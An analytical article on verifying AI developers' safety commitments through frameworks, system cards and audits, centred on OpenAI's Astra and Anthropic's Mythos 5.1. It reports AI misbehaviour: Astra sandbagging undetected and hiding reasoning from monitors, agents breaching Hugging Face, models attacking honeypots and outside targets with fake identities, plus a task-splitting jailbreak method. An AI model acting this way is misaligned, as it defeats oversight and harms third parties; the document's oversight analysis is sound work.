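# How AI developers' safety commitments are checked: public disclosure, system cards, safety reports and audits

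## Safety frameworks, system cards and the promises behind them

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI states which severe risks it tests its models for, which results will make it act, and what it will then do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published their own, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. California lawmakers chose the term "frontier AI framework".

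Safety frameworks and system cards were voluntary at first, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union later drew on them for binding rules. Under both the voluntary promises and the laws, the developer writes the framework, runs most of the tests, judges the results and decides whether to release the model. Regulators, customers and other outsiders who want to check whether it did what it said it would do usually have to start from what it has chosen to publish.

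### From a named risk to a decision

A typical framework links a named risk to a capability threshold, a test, a safeguard and a decision. The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stated safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, limiting who has access, or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the published frameworks. The features it covers include conditions for halting a release, conditions for halting development itself, and testing that does not underestimate what a model can do.

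OpenAI's framework is a good one to follow from end to end because the company applied the framework's highest threshold for the first time in late summer 2026. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still using its thresholds in September 2026. It covers only "severe harm", by which OpenAI means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Within that limit, the company tracks three kinds of AI ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research.

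OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". Zero-day exploits are attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

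Every model the framework covers goes through automated evaluations, and OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. If the results leave doubt, the company can order "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or studies by outside evaluators. Testers are supposed to use the model's strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses requests, and to treat the result as a lower bound on what the model could do when others use it. OpenAI can also use "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so the scores alone do not decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

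A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development". The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, receives one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside experts may advise, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

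In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, it described further testing in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it assembled a test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer,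 and it gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but the published evidence is a little narrower, covering expert work on a browser and an operating system. The finding therefore rests partly on OpenAI's judgment, which was cautious in this case.

In assessing safeguards, OpenAI considered harm from malicious users and harm from the model acting without authorization. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to talk a model into forbidden cyber assistance, and Sol refused 59%. Earlier that summer, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cyber tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI drew on this incident to build "honeypot" tests, which placed tempting targets around the assigned task. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after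 them in 56% of one set of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable under the framework and released Astra on 3 September, at first limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

### Four kinds of document

The framework is a promise about conduct and contains no evidence that OpenAI or anyone else kept it. Readers can look for that evidence in the system card, which some developers call a model card. It describes a particular model's tests, results, known risks and safeguards. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model, and included some unfavorable findings. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the company's monitors read. Astra could also underperform on purpose without detection when testers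 told it to.

In a risk report, a developer makes a case for how much risk its models pose overall, and publishes it on a schedule instead of with a particular launch. This format suits discussion of internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company, often before its public release or without one. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July has a chapter on risk reports, covering their timing, contents, redactions and external review. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the ordinary shareholder structure that helps choose the company's board, has had the power to request external review of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

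"Transparency report" is now mostly a legal term for the document that state laws require when a developer releases a model. A system card can serve as one if it has the required contents. The laws have also led to a second kind of framework. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the legal requirements of California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Anyone checking whether OpenAI keeps its promises therefore has to read both frameworks and know which one each promise comes from.

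### Where the promise to publish comes from

Publishing a document with each model is an older practice than the frameworks and originally had a different purpose. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, many of them at Google, proposed that a short "model card" should accompany every trained model. It would describe the model's intended uses, the uses that were out of scope, the data its makers had used and how well it performed for different groups of people. Their two worked examples were a model that detected smiles in photographs and one that detected toxic comments. They worried that a system might work well on average but badly for, say, older women, and that a buyer would have no way of knowing. Their proposal did not address bioweapons or cyberattacks. Developers kept the name and the practice but changed what the cards covered.

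On 21 July 2023, President Biden convened seven AI companies at the White House, and they pledged to the US government that they would publish safety information about their models. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the official fact sheet, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text of the commitments is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Under the sixth of eight commitments, the companies would publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations the company had carried out, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, the results of adversarial testing, and, so far as the company could responsibly disclose them,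 results on dangerous capabilities.

That list of contents is fairly full, but it includes no deadline for publication. A company that published its report two months after launch could argue that it had kept its word. The missing deadline began to matter in the spring of 2025, when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing its model card.

The scope was also loose. In July the commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. That September's version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compared models with the most advanced model of the company making the pledge. It is unclear from the text whether "current" means at the time of release or in the summer of 2023. If it means the summer of 2023, nearly every serious model since then is in scope. If it means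 at the time of release, the July wording would let a company in second place release a powerful new model without a report, because a rival already had a better one. Under the September wording, the same company would have to report on each new flagship, but not on a cheaper model that millions of people might use more. The companies also intended these pledges to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

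The pledge to publish a whole framework came at the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024 (UK government, *AI Seoul Summit 2024*). The UK government published the pledge on 21 May in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed at first, including xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu. The government added more signatories in February 2025.

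*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA reproduces in full, commits its signatories to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. They agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and to explain what they would do if a risk reached one. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also reaffirmed their earlier practice of reporting publicly on capabilities and limitations.

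Two of the eight numbered commitments cover what companies tell outsiders. Under commitment VII, companies will tell the public how they are carrying out the first six commitments, except where this would raise risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still give the details they can't publish to "trusted actors", such as their home governments or an appointed body, "as appropriate".

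Under Commitment VIII, companies will explain "how, if at all," external actors are involved in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety framework and their adherence to it. These actors include outside testers, governments, civil society, academics and the public.

Because commitment VIII includes the words "if at all", a company that gives outsiders no access to its models can keep the commitment by saying so. It may not stay silent, which helps readers of safety reports, who otherwise can't tell whether a missing outside test never took place or just wasn't mentioned. Commitment VII is less precise, because each company weighs its own commercial secrets against the benefit to society. It is also unclear what the trusted actors should receive, or when. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses that problem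 for models still in training.

### The questions a checker has to answer

Checking a developer against its framework means answering four questions in this order: whether it promised something, whether the promise is specific enough to break, whether there is evidence of what the developer did, and whether that evidence is true.

People often don't check whether a company made a promise or only stated an expectation. OpenAI wrote in its framework that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a Critical level. By 7 August 2026, it could no longer rule out that level for Astra. Eleven days later, it still described the revision as future work in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Critics can fairly say that OpenAI missed its expectation, but it is hard to say that it broke a promise, because it had only said what it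 expected to do.

The rule on halting development is a promise, but it is hard to check whether OpenAI kept it. OpenAI was to halt until it had "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It did not promise to publish that standard in advance or to let anyone else judge whether it was good enough. In August it stopped the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and continued the work that met them. The wording allows this to be read either as a halt until the controls existed or as never quite a halt. The pledge that accompanied OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), to publish its findings with each frontier model release, is easier to check. People may disagree about what counts as a frontier model, but once they settle that, they can tell whether OpenAI kept its word by comparing dates.

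Much of the evidence that would settle a dispute stays inside the company. OpenAI has committed to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary. The public gets a statement of the tests, the results and the reasoning behind a release, which OpenAI may redact or summarize to protect its intellectual property or safety. Outsiders can therefore read the group's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient, but generally not the report it relied on.

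Evidence can also be wrong because of an honest mistake. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the system card to clarify how the honeypot tests related to the model's training and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. That caveat limits how much reassurance readers can take from Astra's clean record in those tests. On 22 September the company corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the original runs. A reader with only the card could not have caught that error, but someone who reran the test might have.

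## How much developers owe the public

OpenAI never promised to publish the reports that its Safety Advisory Group relies on, so it breaks no promise by keeping them private. But whether it should have to publish them, or at least show them to someone outside the company, depends a good deal on who would read them and what those readers could do with the information.

### The case for publishing

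In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI developers to undergo audits. He then asked three experts to help the state find another approach. Their working group's June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), called the approach "trust but verify". The state would rely on developers' expertise, because they know their own technology best, but have someone else check their claims.

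Bommasani and colleagues draw much of their case from history. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. When American regulators first acted, in 1966, they required only a one-line warning on each pack. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled future warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company told the public that such projections were uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a company with private knowledge of its product's risks should not be the only one to decide what everybody else learns, though they do not accuse AI companies of having the same motives as the tobacco and oil companies.

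The comparison is imperfect, and in one respect it understates the problem. Doctors could count lung cancer cases without help from tobacco companies, but nobody outside an AI company can observe a model it uses only internally unless the company gives them access.

People outside the companies also bear part of the risk. Hospital patients, for example, have no say in a model's release but could be harmed if someone uses it to attack the hospital's computers. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that the public should hear of new capabilities sooner after developers notice them, so that people can prepare. Bommasani and colleagues often prefer public disclosure to disclosure only to governments, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm and governments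 have limited resources.

Lawmakers need the evidence too. If they write rules early, they may lock in bad ones, and if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. Scott Singer, a lead writer of the California report, later led a Carnegie Endowment group that studied how to put the report's ideas into practice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, explains that California's 2025 law, SB 53, is meant to ease lawmakers' dilemma by generating evidence for later policy. Under the law, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies gain powers to verify their claims. The group calls the law a first step and thinks California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

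The arrangement depends on companies disclosing specific information. If a developer writes only that it takes cyber risk seriously, lawmakers have nothing they can verify or learn from.

### Cotra's argument for public evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks public disclosure should come before reliance on auditors' verdicts, at least for the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. The alternative is to let independent auditors see everything and publish only whether the company passed.

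An accountant can audit a company's books because accountants broadly agree on what counts as revenue. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has comparable methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those benchmarks. Nobody can confidently put a limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems that improve their successors might suddenly become far more capable. Most of the companies' safety claims are also too general to confirm or refute. An auditor who declares an AI company safe is therefore offering a scientific opinion, and readers who see only that opinion can't judge whether it is sound.

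Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and to publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an investigator was not lying, but they could form their own view of the hard judgments. Other companies could also copy safety methods that work. Lawyers and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share such details privately, so researchers learn from one another's system cards and risk reports. These documents generally contain too little detail to be as useful as they could be. Scientists with no stake in faster development could join the debate over standards. A company would also find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator, because other scientists could see how superficial the investigation was.

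Cotra's argument is stronger on whether a safeguard is good enough than on whether a developer followed its own procedure. An auditor can establish from company records whether a promised test took place before a release, even without a settled science of alignment. Cotra does not oppose such audits, and calls verifying commitments a valuable role. She also concedes that full openness is not achievable. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

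### The reasons for withholding

The most serious objection is that published details help attackers. People can use a description of the filters that block bioweapons questions to evade them, and a misaligned model could learn from an account of how its developer monitors it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a developer can usually explain how it trains a model to behave well without exposing any particular weakness. The workings of a monitor or filter are riskier to publish, so they recommend giving the public a general account and giving trusted outsiders the details. They cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, without Anthropic first publishing the details of its defenses.

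Bommasani and colleagues take a similar view. They would publish general information about risks, especially risks already demonstrated in other models, and tell the people who can fix a specific flaw about it before anyone announces it. This seems right for flaws that somebody can fix quickly, but it helps less with a weakness that persists for years, because the developer can always say it is too early to publish.

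Disclosure can also expose trade secrets. If a developer reveals what share of its computing power goes to internal models, competitors may learn its research strategy and may speed up their own work in response. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summary figures, delaying some details and giving the rest to regulators or to reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements. This concern is in some tension with Cotra's view that it is good for competitors to learn from one another. But she mostly wants them to learn how to train and monitor models safely, and a company can publish much of that without revealing how it allocates its computing power.

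Cost is probably the weakest objection to disclosure for the largest companies. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers already produce much of the relevant information for their own use. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the extra expense to come from setting up a reporting system, though they did not measure it. The same duties might be much harder for a small company to meet, which is one reason most proposals exempt small developers.

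A harder objection to answer is that a company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason to test less. It also has a reason to keep its promises vague, since critics can more easily show that it broke a precise one. In a comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested that the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk might make it safest for a company's staff to avoid the subject. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes an exemption for statements made in good faith. That partly answers the objection, but it doesn't help a company that fears embarrassment more than a fine.

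Redaction helps little here, because the public may need to know the very result that embarrasses the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers keep some findings confidential so that companies fear scrutiny less, though they admit that regulators may still dislike what they see. Confidentiality may get more problems fixed, but it leaves the public knowing less about them.

A better approach is to set the questions in advance, so that a company that avoids a subject leaves a visible gap. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that a provider can meet the requirements of the European Union's code of practice while disclosing little, because the provider largely decides what is relevant. She proposes that the regulator keep a public list of the points at which developers make value judgments and have them explain each one. Her example is OpenAI's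 decision, in some tests of Astra's dangerous abilities, to count the model's refusals as successes. OpenAI chose to risk overstating what Astra could do. That choice is defensible, and OpenAI disclosed it to some extent, but nothing obliged the company to present it as a judgment about which error would be worse.

### What developers say they owe

Most developers now accept a duty to publish something. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed federal rules requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework, certify that they are following it, and publish a system card when they deploy a model. Developers could redact sensitive information, but lying about compliance would be illegal, so that existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who exposed the lie. Anthropic's example cutoffs for the largest developers were annual revenue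 of about $100 million or annual research or capital spending of about $1 billion.

Under that plan, the company would vouch for itself. Critics made the same complaint about SB 53. In January 2026, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* compared the law with ten principles of AI governance and concluded that it "merely provides disclosure of intentions". The analysis rated the law "partial" on transparency and "vague" on accountability, partly because the law does not require an independent audit. That conclusion is a little unfair, since the law also requires incident reports and forbids misleading statements about compliance. But a ban on misleading statements deters a company only if someone can discover them, and a published framework does not by itself give anyone the means to do so.

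Anthropic has since moved toward its critics. In June 2026, its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) described transparency alone as "not sufficient" and called for independent evaluators. It also proposed that someone who reads only the public version of a risk report should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach roughly the same conclusion about the overall risk as someone who has read the full version. Ordinary readers can't check whether a company has met this standard, because they can't compare the two versions. Under the proposal, evaluators would therefore receive the full version and publish a review, including whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they disagreed with the company's main claims.

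The same month, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that developers publish frameworks and reports, with redactions, and undergo annual outside audits. OpenAI also wanted a federal body to evaluate the most capable models before release, and the developer to then publish the findings and its response. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objected that the plan's most important requirements, including comparable reports and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. This objection is close to Cotra's and also applies to much of Anthropic's plan.

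*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no commitment in Google DeepMind's framework to publish evaluation reports when the company deploys a model. If a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company would "aim to share relevant information" with governments, and would choose what to include. Google had separately promised public reports in the 2023 White House commitments, so a reader of the framework alone would underestimate what it had promised.

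### Who should see what

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 accepted that trusted outsiders should receive details the public does not. Later proposals make finer distinctions, and together they suggest four audiences, each receiving more detail than the last.

| Audience | Suitable information | What the audience can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The framework, test methods and results, known limitations, the reasoning behind a release, a general account of safeguards, and a note of what the developer redacted | Compare promises with conduct and question weak reasoning |
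| Vetted researchers | Prompts, test records, model access and details of attacks, on agreed terms | Repeat tests and look for flaws |
| Auditors | Unredacted reports, internal records and answers from staff | Judge whether the developer followed its framework and whether its redactions hide anything important |
| Regulators | Incident reports, confidential risk summaries and security documents | Investigate, warn other agencies and impose penalties |

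Charnock and colleagues would start by having developers disclose four things about their internal models: the worrying behavior they monitor for and how they plan to respond, any large gap between their internal and public models, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Developers would update this information every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly.

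Researchers need more information than the public does. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a range of information a company could give evaluators about its safeguards, from a list of its safety mechanisms to the exact thresholds of its filters and the weights of its classifiers (the models that detect forbidden content). The most detailed information would let evaluators test the safeguards much more precisely, but it would also do much more damage if it leaked.

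When a company cannot release something even to vetted researchers, it can at least disclose that the material exists. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers register what they are withholding and why, and release it once the risk has fallen.

Regulators have powers that auditors lack, but they do not necessarily need to see more. An auditor may spend weeks reading internal documents that a state agency has no staff to read. The agency, unlike the auditor, can punish a company. It can also pass some of what it learns to the public. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that the government receive confidential filings and publish an annual report of aggregate findings. Aggregate findings can show whether the industry is improving, but readers usually could not tell from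 them whether a particular company had kept its word.

How much auditors can tell the public depends on their agreement with the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a range from complete silence to a detailed report. One possible agreement would let the developer block publication of the findings but require disclosure of the review's purpose and dates. METR had to make similar decisions when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR stood by its conclusions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but acknowledged that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must show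 the assessor and what the assessor may tell the public.

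## What a system card shows and what a reader can check

Auditors may see a developer's internal records, but most other people who want to check its conduct have little beyond the system card. Two cards from September 2026 show how much these readers can check, because the developers released their models two days apart and ran some of the same tests. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI published its card for Astra on 3 September. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to people and organizations it has vetted.

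### The parts of a card

Cards usually open with a description of the model, most of which a reader has to take on trust. Anthropic lists broad kinds of training data (public web pages, private datasets, text that other models wrote) and says the model's knowledge ends in June 2026. OpenAI says even less about Astra's training. Mistakes in this part are almost impossible to spot from outside. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first said the model had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test. Anthropic later corrected this, because the model had also trained on the public test set, and replaced a chart of scores on that test set with one of scores on puzzles the model had not trained on. Readers learned of both problems only because Anthropic told them.

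Capability tests measure what a model can do for customers and for attackers. In dangerous areas, developers often compare the model with human experts. Anthropic and OpenAI both used the Virology Capabilities Test, on which expert virologists average 22.1%. Anthropic treats a score at that average as notable, while OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. OpenAI reports 55.78% for Astra, or 63.11% if refusals count as correct. The Astra system card also includes a score of 57.8% from SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped create the test. SecureBio excludes the questions a model refuses.

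All of these scores are far above the experts' scores, so how refusals are counted hardly affects the comparison. On another OpenAI biology test, which covers hands-on knowledge that laboratory workers rarely write down, counting refusals as successes raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90%, moving it past the 80% mark.

In alignment tests, developers look for harmful or dishonest behavior that nobody asked for. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, carry out the next step of each. OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. A reader can use these counts to confirm the 53% drop that OpenAI reports. But OpenAI judged misbehavior by reading the models' chains of thought, and it says elsewhere in the card that Astra puts less incriminating information there than Sol did. Some of the drop could therefore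 come from Astra revealing less, and the published figures don't show how much.

Safeguard tests measure whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether the filters around it work. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation) and to 99.53% with the system prompt used in Anthropic's app. Anthropic published both figures, which is useful because businesses that build on the model may write different instructions or none.

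Anthropic also hired outsiders to attack Fable's cyber filters. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on this and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak (a trick that works on many different forbidden requests), but it reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked innocent. Four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit, after a weaker model supplied important steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. It may be right, but it cites no test of this.

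Findings from outside testers are often the most informative part of a system card, as long as readers notice what the testers set out to do. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days but based its assessment mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR wrote that it had not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In its summary, Anthropic calls METR's findings "consistent with" its own assessment of the model's ability to speed up AI research. That is accurate, but a hurried reader could think METR had confirmed that the model was under the threshold.

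Outsiders sometimes find what a developer's own tests miss. OpenAI's honeypot tests had recorded no attacks by Astra, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found some in simulations of hard cyber tests in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. In some runs it created fake identities to get malicious code into other people's software.

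The developer has to state in the card whether the model crosses each threshold, often in only a paragraph or two. A reader can compare this part of the card with the framework, and it is where the developer's judgment matters most.

### One claim through two cards

OpenAI and Anthropic each had to decide whether their model had reached the top cyber threshold in their framework. OpenAI's is the Critical level, which a model meets if it can attack hardened systems largely on its own. Anthropic's is Tier 2 of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. A Tier 2 model can carry out whole cyber operations on its own, "with novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence". A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known techniques but still needs people for large operations.

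The thresholds are similar but not the same, so the two companies could reach different answers about equally capable models without either being wrong. They did reach different answers, with OpenAI putting Astra at Critical and Anthropic putting Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, though Anthropic said the model was getting closer to Tier 2.

| Step | Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Astra (OpenAI) | What an outsider can do |
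|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Tier 2 | Critical | Check for consistency with the framework |
| Public test | ExploitBench: full exploits in 222 of 410 runs | ExploitBench: 100% | Repeat it, but only with access to a model whose cyber safeguards are off |
| Private test | OSS-Fuzz: top score on 17 targets | Sandbox Bench: 10 of 22 targets | Take it on trust |
| Open-ended expert assessment | None listed | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Take it on trust until the software makers publish details |
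| Outside test of capability | None listed | Irregular: 86 of 226 challenges | Take it on trust, or ask the tester |
| Decision | Tier 1 | Critical | Check for consistency with the results |

ExploitBench should be the easiest step to compare because it is public and both companies ran it, but they calculated their scores differently. The benchmark contains 41 flaws in V8 and awards up to 16 "flags" for each one as a model gets closer to running its own code on the target. OpenAI's Astra scored 100%. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 flags, or 12.61 when the test software prompted it to keep trying. OpenAI pools five attempts at each flaw and gives full marks if any of them succeeds, while Anthropic's averages cover every attempt. A model that built a full exploit exactly once in five tries at every flaw would score 100% by OpenAI's method but succeed in 20% of runs by Anthropic's count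 of full exploits. Anthropic also gives a pooled figure, but it covers three attempts rather than five. Astra may well be the stronger model, but readers can't tell from these numbers by how much.

Anthropic and OpenAI also ran ExploitGym, a larger public test with 869 flaws, under different conditions. Anthropic gave its model two or six hours for each flaw. OpenAI set no time limit but capped the amount of text its model could produce. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score as 42.4%, which is not directly comparable with Anthropic's results. Anthropic also had the model under test judge whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, which is a weak check.

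Even public tests like these can be hard for outsiders to repeat. When someone asks Fable 5.1 for help with an exploit, its filters usually pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Fable's performance on cyber tasks is therefore nearly identical to Opus 4.8's, so a member of the public who ran ExploitBench on Fable would mostly be measuring the older model. With its ordinary safeguards on, Astra completes 2.4% of OpenAI's tasks in building proof-of-concept exploits. For vetted defenders in OpenAI's Daybreak Blue program, it completes 92%. The safeguards that make it reasonable to release these models also prevent most outsiders from checking how dangerous the models would be without safeguards. The only easy solution I know of is to give more vetted researchers access.

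Readers can check even less of the private tests. Sandbox Bench is OpenAI's own set of 22 targets, nearly all with undisclosed flaws, so the company withholds the names of the software. It also withholds the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into. Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours, but OpenAI's experts then found that the build it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to break into the public version. The account is more believable because it includes the attack on the weaker build. If the software makers later publish notices about these flaws, outsiders will be able to confirm part of the account.

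The strongest outside evidence on Astra partly conflicts with OpenAI's finding. Irregular, a security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and used zero-day flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts let Astra run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers for many hours, which may explain the difference. OpenAI took the more cautious reading, which readers can see because it published Irregular's result.

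Anthropic's decision is harder to assess. Anthropic says it has "yet to see novel offensive capability" in Mythos 5.1, but three of its four cyber tests start from a known flaw and require the model to build an attack on it. In one, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 trials, without the browser's outer defenses in place. Only in OSS-Fuzz must the model find a flaw itself, and none of the four tests whether it can keep its access to a defended network while people try to remove it. Anthropic may be right about Tier 1, but these tests were unlikely to show a Tier 2 ability even if the model had one.

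### Where cards fall short

Anthropic does not state a cyber score that would have put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card, and again reported no sign of novel offensive ability. If scores can keep rising without changing that conclusion, readers need to know what would change it.

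Anthropic sets a clearer threshold for AI research. In its CoBench test, a model must find the causes of real problems that the company's engineers have already solved. Anthropic says that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85%, so readers know in advance which results would be worrying.

Even a stated threshold helps only if the developer abides by it. In a test of running covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but simulated targets were part of the test's design, so that objection would have applied to any high score.

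Missing test conditions are a less obvious problem. OpenAI says that four private organizations tried to jailbreak Astra and that none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet its criteria. It doesn't name the organizations or say how many hours they spent. Finding no jailbreak in a month of testing is stronger evidence than finding none in an afternoon. Anthropic's figures for Trajectory Labs show that a company can publish such details safely.

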